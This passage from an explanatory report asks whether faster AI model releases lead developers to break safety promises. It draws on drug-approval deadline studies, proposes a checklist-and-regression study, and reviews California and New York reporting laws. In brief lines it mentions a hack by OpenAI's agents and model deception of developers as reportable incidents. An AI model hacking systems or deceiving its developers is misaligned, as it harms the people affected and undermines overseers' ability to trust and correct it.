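FDA officials had an interest in defending their agency, but they were also well placed to know its records. Their result does not show that deadlines are harmless, since a sample of a few hundred drugs can easily miss a moderate effect. Carpenter and colleagues concede that their results vary somewhat with the statistical model, although none of their checks found significantly fewer problems among drugs approved before deadlines. Whether deadlines affect drug safety remains in doubt, though their effect on the timing of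 approvals is well established.

### December, month-ends and national holidays

Regulators also seem to hurry before dates that aren't legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 18.64% of all these approvals, where an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month, which in the United States had about 45% more approvals than other ten-day periods.

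The researchers know of no agency with a calendar-year quota. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so if it were trying to improve its annual figures, approvals would surge in September rather than December. The researchers think staff like to finish pending work before a natural break.

If regulators rush approvals before holidays, each country's surge should follow its own calendar. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere were slightly below normal. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before Lunar New Year, while those in the United States and Europe fell. A worldwide cycle in drug development could explain a surge in December, but not these differences between countries. The rise before Lunar New Year is only weakly significant, perhaps because the sample includes Japan, which has celebrated New Year on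 1 January since the 1870s.

Cohen and colleagues then counted reports of adverse effects, meaning suspected harm from a drug. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The table gives their estimates as percentages, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Approved in | Reports received in | Difference in adverse effects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
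| December | United States | 23% more | 0% to 51% more |
| December | European Union | 18% more | 6% to 32% more |
| Last ten days of a month | United States | 24% more | 8% to 42% more |
| Last ten days of a month | European Union | 8% more | 0% to 17% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | United States | 144% more | 38% to 331% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | European Union | 27% fewer | 48% fewer to 2% more |
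| Week before Lunar New Year | Both | 1% more | 30% fewer to 46% more |

The holiday is the most persuasive part of this design because Thanksgiving has no bearing on how dangerous a drug is. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving showed extra harm in the United States but not in Europe. There was no clear difference before Lunar New Year, when Western regulators had no reason to rush. The researchers had no data on adverse effects in Asia, so they could not check whether drugs approved there before Lunar New Year did more harm, and the holiday evidence on harm comes only from Thanksgiving.

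The evidence also looks weaker for the gravest effects. American drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about 67% more reported deaths than other drugs, a statistically significant difference. The FDA does not rush before that holiday, so something other than haste must have produced the gap. Drugs approved in a single week can evidently differ a lot from the rest by chance or for reasons the controls miss.

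Based on the published averages, the FDA approved only about 85 drugs in the weeks before Thanksgiving over 36 years combined. The researchers enter a drug once for each disease it treats, so one harmful drug with many uses could count several times. Their error estimates account for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for repeated entries of the same drug, so the correct intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

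The December result is more robust because it rests on about 500 American drugs and also appears in Europe. The effect was larger in years with a bigger rush. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, American drugs approved that month had about 10% more adverse effects per drug, and the European figure was similar. Of all the drug evidence, this comes closest to a cadence effect, because adverse effects per drug rose when an agency approved more drugs in a month.

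### How a deadline lowers the standard for approval

Cohen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A regulator believes that a drug has a probability *p* of being safe. Approving it brings a benefit *R*, but if the drug proves unsafe the regulator also bears a larger cost *C*. The regulator can instead wait one period, at a cost *d*, and learn for certain whether the drug is safe. Approving now is worth *R* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Waiting is worth *pR* − *d*, because the regulator will then approve only a safe drug. Approving now is better when

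*p* > 1 − *d* / (*C* − *R*)

and rejecting now is better than waiting when *p* < *d* / *R*. Between these two values, the regulator waits.

Suppose *R* is 1, *C* is 5 and waiting usually costs 0.2. The regulator approves any drug that is more than 95% likely to be safe, rejects any below 20%, and studies the rest further. Before a holiday, the cost of waiting doubles to 0.4. The approval threshold falls to 90%, so the regulator now approves drugs that are 90% to 95% likely to be safe instead of studying them further. Between 5% and 10% of these drugs are unsafe, and another period of study would have identified all the unsafe ones.

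The model also predicts more rejections before a holiday, because the lower threshold rises from 20% to 40%. The researchers could not test this because they had no dates for rejections. They suspect that real regulators lean towards approval when rushed. Everyone can count the approvals at the end of the year, harm from a bad drug may take years to emerge, and drug companies and patients often protest rejections.

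### Whether difficult drugs are left until last

Although holiday dates are fixed, regulators choose which drugs to approve before them. If reviewers put off difficult or weak applications until December, drugs approved that month would do more harm even if nobody rushed. Comparing drugs by approval date cannot by itself rule this out.

Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target and had not spent unusually long under review. Controlling for priority status and market size did not remove the December result. But no measure of novelty would reflect any doubts a reviewer had about a clinical trial.

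Drugs approved in January would provide a useful check. If regulators only moved risky drugs from January into December, the January drugs should be safer than usual, and the average harm across both months should not change. If hurried reviews made drugs more harmful, that average should rise.

Another check uses the date a decision was due instead of the date the FDA approved the drug. The due date is set by when the company applied, six or ten months earlier, so reviewers cannot fill December with difficult cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated due dates for American drugs approved after 1998 to see whether companies timed their applications to get a lax December review. They found no surge of applications due in December. Drugs due that month had about 12% fewer adverse effects than drugs due in other months, but the interval ran from 41% fewer to 31% more.

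That is good evidence against gaming by companies, but it doesn't support haste as the explanation either. If December reviews are worse, drugs due in December should do more harm on average, but only a little, because the FDA decides on many of them in other months. Suppose the FDA approves 40% of drugs due in December during that month, and 12% of all other drugs. A 20% increase in harm from December approval would then raise the average for drugs due in December by only about 6%, which this sample is far too small to detect.

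The same worry applies to the legal deadlines, because the FDA can approve easy drugs early and leave hard ones until just before the deadline. This is less of a concern in the 2012 study because its comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, which may have been the hardest of all. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and report that the results agreed. That comparison is more convincing, although methods for detecting side effects improved between the two periods.

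### What reports of adverse effects measure

The number of adverse effects reported for a drug depends on how many people take it. When Cohen and colleagues controlled for the number of American prescriptions, the December difference did not shrink and was about 41%. December drugs had also been on the market for slightly less time than others approved in the same year, which should have reduced the number of reports about them.

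Doctors, patients and manufacturers file reports, but many harmful reactions go unreported. As with undetected fraud, this distorts the comparison only if the share missed differs between the groups. That could happen if doctors watch some kinds of drug more closely and regulators tend to approve those kinds in December. Black-box warnings and withdrawals depend less directly on the number of reports, but the FDA decides on most of them, and officials who know they hurried a review might watch that drug more carefully afterwards.

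Cohen and colleagues also estimate how many deaths the December rush causes. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. A 20% increase in those reports would add roughly 18,500 a year. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which implies some 1,400 extra deaths. Other assumptions give up to 9,000. These estimates are rough because they treat every reported death as one the drug caused. The researchers also could not measure how many patients benefited from drugs that a stricter review would have delayed or rejected.

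Neither study counts broken commitments. An FDA team that approves a drug on the last permitted day has met its deadline, even if it rushed its work on the label.

### Launches tied to conferences and rivals

The nearest AI counterpart to a holiday is an annual developer conference. Companies usually announce the date months ahead, before anyone knows how the newest model will do in its safety tests. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference in November 2023. Postponing a model meant to be the centrepiece of the conference would be embarrassing, so companies have an added reason not to wait, much as regulators do before a holiday.

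A company's conference would be a credible test of whether deadlines cause lapses only if the analyst followed every model scheduled for it, including those the company postponed. Otherwise, a company that held back its most worrying model would appear to have had a safe conference. As in the Thanksgiving check, the analyst could also compare a company facing a deadline with one without a deadline. If deadlines cause lapses, Google's system cards should be late more often than usual around its May conference, but Anthropic's should not. If both companies' cards were late more often, an industry-wide cause would be more likely.

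Conferences also attract reporters, so the analyst should count only lapses that anyone can check at every release, such as a missing system card.

Competition can also push developers to release early. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two companies whose products improve the longer they develop them. The first to release wins the larger share of the market. Both would prefer to wait, but neither can trust the other to, so both release too early. Suppose a product reaches 63% of its potential quality after a year, the companies discount future profits at 25% a year, and the first to release takes 60% of the market. Under Qi's equations, a company without rivals would release after about 19 months, while two competitors would release after about 6.

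These figures illustrate the incentive but do not estimate its size. Qi also assumes that a better-developed model is always safer, although further training can give a model new dangerous abilities.

Rivals seem to have influenced some real launches. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference, after a week of catastrophic-risk tests. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's leaders had Google in mind. Qi's own example is from December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources from other planned products to respond faster.

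The Code Red alone would make a poor natural experiment. California's safety law took effect the following month, so scrutiny probably rose at the same time. The main allegation that followed, about GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned a rule OpenAI had written eight months before the Code Red.

A rival's launch is more useful if it came as a surprise and the developer already had a planned date on record, because the analyst could then see whether the developer moved its own launch forward. The comparison should include every model the developer was preparing, since the developer will probably bring forward only those that are nearly ready. Rivals may also react to each other. If Google launches early because it has heard that OpenAI is about to launch, Google's launch is partly a result of OpenAI's plans and is no longer an outside event.

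Even a rival's unexpected launch can change press attention as well as the pace of release. Two launches in one week may divide the few reporters who read system cards, or prompt them to compare the two cards line by line. Suppose the rival's launch raises the chance of a lapse from 10% to 15%, while divided attention lowers the detection rate from 60% to 40%. Outsiders would record lapses at 6% of releases with or without the rival's launch, so the effect of haste would not show in the record. If reporters instead looked harder, the record would overstate the effect.

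A rival's launch can change what counts as a lapse. Anthropic's old policy had an exception for competition, so conduct that broke the policy one week could have complied with it the next, after a rival launched. A conference date doesn't change a company's promises, so conferences are the better place to look first.

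## What the cases share, and a study that could isolate cadence

Each comparison in the table isolated something, but none isolated the effect of release pace on how well AI developers keep their promises.

| Case | What varied | What the comparison held fixed | What remained confounded or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear inspections | The inspector | The plant | Inspectors' strictness; the absolute detection rate |
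| Arthur Andersen's former clients | Scrutiny after the auditor collapsed | Conduct, since the frauds had already begun | Whether these clients had been as honest as other companies |
| French reactors | Budgets of local watchdog commissions | Detection, for events managers could not hide | Safety gains too small to measure |
| OpenAI's releases, 2023 to 2026 | Release pace | The company | Promises, model ability, scrutiny and staff |
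| Google, xAI and Anthropic | The company | Release pace, roughly | Company age, staffing and promises |
| Pauses in 2026 | Training pace | The company | The incidents behind the pauses; new safeguards |
| Firefox | Length of the release cycle | The company and product | Quality projects, more developers, fewer users |
| Software teams at ING | Release pace | The bank and its compulsory security test | Easier projects in fast teams |
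| Drug approvals before deadlines and holidays | Time pressure on the regulator | The disease; the regulator | Which drugs reviewers left until last |

The nuclear and fraud research separated conduct from detection but did not examine speed. The software and drug research compared fast and slow work, but could not rule out that the fast work differed in other ways. An outside calendar created the time pressure only in the drug cases. Mozilla, OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to speed up or slow down, partly in response to problems with their own products.

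The inspection, fraud and drug studies also had far more data than the comparison of OpenAI's slow and fast periods, which had 13 releases. Feinstein studied more than a thousand inspections, Dyck and colleagues 2,757 companies, and Cohen and colleagues over 3,000 American drug approvals.

A study of AI developers could borrow from several of these cases. The same reviewers would cover several firms, as in the nuclear research. Researchers would count lapses that nobody can hide, like the automatic shutdowns in the French research, and measure testing as well as its results, as in the Firefox research. Nobody has carried out the design proposed below, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

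### One checklist for every release

The researchers would ask the same questions about every release, including coding models, new modes and cheaper variants. They would use only what developers and their outside testers had published, and ignore press reports.

| Question | Answer | What a good answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Did a system card come out by launch day? | Yes or no | A card with little in it |
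| Does the card report each test the developer had promised? | Yes or no for each test | A test that staff ran badly |
| Does it give each risk rating the developer had promised? | Yes or no for each rating | A rating that is too low |
| How many days did outside testers have the model? | A number | Days lost on a faulty or outdated version |

The number of days spent testing is worth recording because haste may reduce testing long before it causes a visible lapse, although short testing is not in itself a lapse.

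The yes-or-no questions follow Wang and colleagues' approach to the White House commitments. They chose this format because narrow questions leave less room for the scorer's judgement, though they acknowledge that it discards information. They also refined their criteria during scoring, whenever scorers disagreed. A study of pace should settle its criteria beforehand, on a practice set of old releases. Otherwise, researchers who expect haste to do harm might unintentionally tighten a criterion when scoring a busy period.

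The researchers would also need to record which promises applied to each release, which can be hard to determine. Wang and colleagues note that in July 2023 the White House commitments covered models more powerful than any the industry had released. That September, the White House changed the wording to models more powerful than the company's own best. Only the September wording would cover a company's most powerful model if a competitor had already released a stronger one.

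Checking every release in this way should make detection nearly equal across developers, however much press attention each one gets. The coders would need copies of each company's website saved on launch day, since a company can add or edit a card later. This approach would miss hidden lapses. For example, it would have recorded GPT-4.1's missing card but not the rushed week of tests before GPT-4o.

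### Separating volume from pace

The researchers would count each developer's lapses in each quarter and fit this equation:

log(expected lapses) = firm effect + period effect + log(releases) + *b* × pace

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so expected lapses are a product of four factors. The equation uses expected lapses because many quarters will have no observed lapses, and zero has no logarithm.

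The firm effect is a constant for each developer that accounts for whatever stays the same about the firm, including its culture and any steady tendency for reviewers to find more of its lapses. The period effect is a constant for each quarter, shared by all developers, that accounts for changes that affect them equally, such as a general rise in scrutiny.

The term log(releases) accounts for volume. The analyst fixes its coefficient at 1, so that doubling the releases doubles the lapses if nothing else changes. This term should count only releases covered by a promise. Pace is the total number of releases in the quarter, because even a variant without a promise takes up staff time.

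The coefficient *b* measures the cadence effect. Each extra release in a quarter multiplies the average number of lapses per release by *e* to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.1, that is an increase of about 10.5%. At that value, a developer that lapses on 10% of its releases when it makes two in a quarter would lapse on about 15% when it makes six. Its expected lapses per quarter would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, compared with 0.6 from volume alone. If *b* is zero, faster release adds lapses only through volume. If *b* is negative, each release becomes less likely to involve a lapse as releases speed up.

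The estimate of *b* depends on developers changing pace at different times. If they all speed up together, the analyst cannot separate the effect of pace from the effects of anything else that changed that quarter. A developer with no lapses adds nothing to the estimate, because its lapse rate is zero in both fast and slow quarters.

The firm effect does not remove changes in culture during the study, such as those that may follow when senior safety staff leave. Companies also slow down when a model worries them, which would make *b* too low. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring planned pace, using conference dates and other launch dates that developers had announced months ahead. Cohen and colleagues similarly used the dates when drug decisions were due. But developers announce few launch dates that early, so this version would have less data.

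### Why press coverage is a poor control

Adding press coverage to the equation as a measure of scrutiny can hide a real effect of pace, because lapses attract coverage. Suppose haste doubles a developer's average number of lapses, outsiders find every one, and each leads to ten articles. If the number of articles is always ten times the number of lapses, fast and slow quarters with equal coverage also have equal numbers of lapses. Comparing those quarters will make it seem that pace makes no difference.

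Launches and lapses both attract coverage, so comparing quarters with equal coverage can even make faster release seem to prevent lapses. If each launch brings five articles and each lapse brings ten, a quarter with six launches and one lapse has 40 articles, the same as a quarter with two launches and three lapses.

Press coverage of unrelated subjects would be a safer control, but the checklist makes such a control largely unnecessary because coders examine every release, whether or not reporters write about it.

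### Checking the result

Scrutiny could still distort the result if coders were stricter with developers in the news. Scrutiny would matter more if the researchers extended the study to lapses found by watchdogs and reporters. To test for this distortion, they could count the lapses that outsiders discover each quarter in releases more than a year old, which the developer's current pace cannot have caused. If outsiders find more of these lapses while the developer is releasing quickly, scrutiny is probably rising with pace, and *b* is probably too high. To check the coders, the researchers could have them rescore some old releases with each new batch and see whether the scores change.

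The researchers should also re-estimate *b* leaving out one developer at a time, because a single firm may account for the whole result. OpenAI made 32 of the 82 releases that LM Market Cap lists for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek over 180 days. If *b* fell from 0.10 to 0.01 without OpenAI, the finding would be about OpenAI rather than AI developers in general.

Another useful check is to calculate how much detection rates would have to differ to explain the result. Suppose coders record lapses at 12% of releases in slow quarters and 18% in fast ones, a ratio of 1.5. Then:

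true ratio = 1.5 × detection rate in slow quarters ÷ detection rate in fast quarters

If the detection rate in fast quarters is within 20% of the rate in slow ones, the true ratio lies between 1.25 and about 1.9. Haste would have no effect only if the detection rate were 1.5 times as high in fast quarters. That is impossible if coders find more than two-thirds of lapses in slow quarters, because the fast-quarter rate would then exceed 100%.

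These limits are more credible if somebody has measured detection, as other industries have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other systems supplement the main one.

For AI releases, the researchers could estimate what share of lapses they detect from the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 lapses, and a second reviewer who searches the same releases finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. If the second reviewer found half of all lapses, just as she found half of the first reviewer's, there are 30 in total, and together they have found 25, or 83%. If both tend to notice the same obvious lapses, the true total is higher and their detection rate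 is lower.

### How many releases the study needs

A simple version of the study would compare the share of releases with a lapse in fast and slow periods. The usual formula for the number of releases needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two lapse rates, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a significant difference to 5% if haste had no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. For lapse rates of 20% and 40%, the formula gives (1.27 + 0.53)² ÷ 0.04, or about 82 releases in each group and 164 in total.

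SwiftAlerts counted only 44 major releases by five developers from 2023 to mid-2026. If these were split evenly between fast and slow periods, the study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling of the lapse rate from 20% to 40%. If haste tripled the rate to 60%, 44 releases would be nearly enough for 80% power. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would require 164 releases, which would take about 13 years to collect at the 2023 to mid-2026 pace.

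Including minor releases makes the study much more practical. LM Market Cap lists 82 releases from the same five developers over 180 days, so 164 would take about a year. If a promise applied to only half of the releases, it would take about two years to reach 164 that it covered.

The study may need more than 164 releases, because releases from one developer in the same quarter are not independent, as OpenAI's missing risk tiers suggest. If each developer makes four releases a quarter and their outcomes are correlated at 0.3, the study needs 1.9 times as many releases, or about 156 in each group.

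Smaller effects require far more data. To distinguish a lapse rate of 10% from one of 15%, the study would need about 686 releases in each group, or more than eight years of releases at the faster count. Finding no significant difference after a year or two would therefore be weak evidence that faster release doesn't cause more lapses.

### What California and New York will collect

Voluntary disclosure is too uneven to provide comparable data. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations among the leading ones and limited progress among the rest. It concluded that the public does not know how common serious incidents are. State laws could make reporting more uniform.

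California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much of the checklist. At or before deployment, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The law does not require developers to report how many days testers had, so a sentence naming the testers might be enough. Developers must also publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, which would help researchers work out which promises applied to each release.

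The law is less useful for deciding which releases to count. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes some smaller models. Each developer also explains in its own framework when an update is substantial enough to need a new report. A developer that applied this test more loosely in months with many releases would file fewer reports per release in those months. Researchers should keep their own list of releases. They would also have to check the reports themselves because, as Gallagher points out, the law doesn't provide for independent verification.

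Incident reports under SB 53 will be harder to use. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

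Outsiders cannot see the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but its figures will be anonymous and combined. Without separate figures for each company and quarter, researchers could not fit the equation. The state could run the analysis itself and publish only the estimate of *b*, or it could publish each company's counts under a code number. With so few large developers, though, readers could probably guess which company was which.

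New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The article advises companies to record when they learned those facts and who assessed them. An auditor with access to these records could test whether staff respond more slowly in busy periods.

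WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that members of the public can also report suspected incidents and that the state will publish an annual summary. Reports from outsiders would give the state a partial check on what companies leave out. Illinois may provide a stronger check because its law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If auditors examined a random sample of releases from both fast and slow periods, they could find lapses that the checklist would miss.

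### How a reporting duty changes detection

A new duty to report incidents lengthens companies' records even if their conduct stays the same, and it can lengthen some much more than others. Suppose an open developer disclosed 80% of its incidents before a law took effect, a secretive one disclosed 40%, and both disclose 96% afterwards. If neither changes its conduct, the open developer's count rises by 20% and the secretive one's by 140%. The period effect accounts only for the change they share. If the secretive developer also sped up its releases that year, the analyst would wrongly attribute part of its increase to pace.

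To avoid this, the researchers could give each developer one firm effect for the period before the law and another for the period after it. They would then compare fast and slow quarters only under the same rules, but would have less data for estimating *b*.

A duty to report also does little if a company doesn't notice its incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have less to report. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without the monitoring needed to protect the public. OpenAI has called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule could make AI development safer while increasing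 the number of recorded incidents.

Penalties can also affect what companies report. Wei and Heim found that other industries rarely use one reporting system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages candour. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to report an incident is a violation, which encourages reporting. But breaking the developer's own framework is also a violation, which could discourage honest reports that might reveal a breach.

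Early counts need particular caution. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that California had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details. It also lists "discover", which determines when the 15-day deadline starts, among the law's undefined terms. Reports could therefore increase simply because companies learned how to file them or agreed on what "discover" means.

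The New York and Illinois laws will not create a clean natural experiment, because they take effect at the same time and will probably cover many of the same large developers. California's lawsuit may also force OpenAI, but not its competitors, to hand over internal records, and neither a firm effect nor a period effect would account for that. The checklist would be less vulnerable to these changes if coders applied the same questions to releases before and after January 2027 and counted only what each developer had published by launch day.
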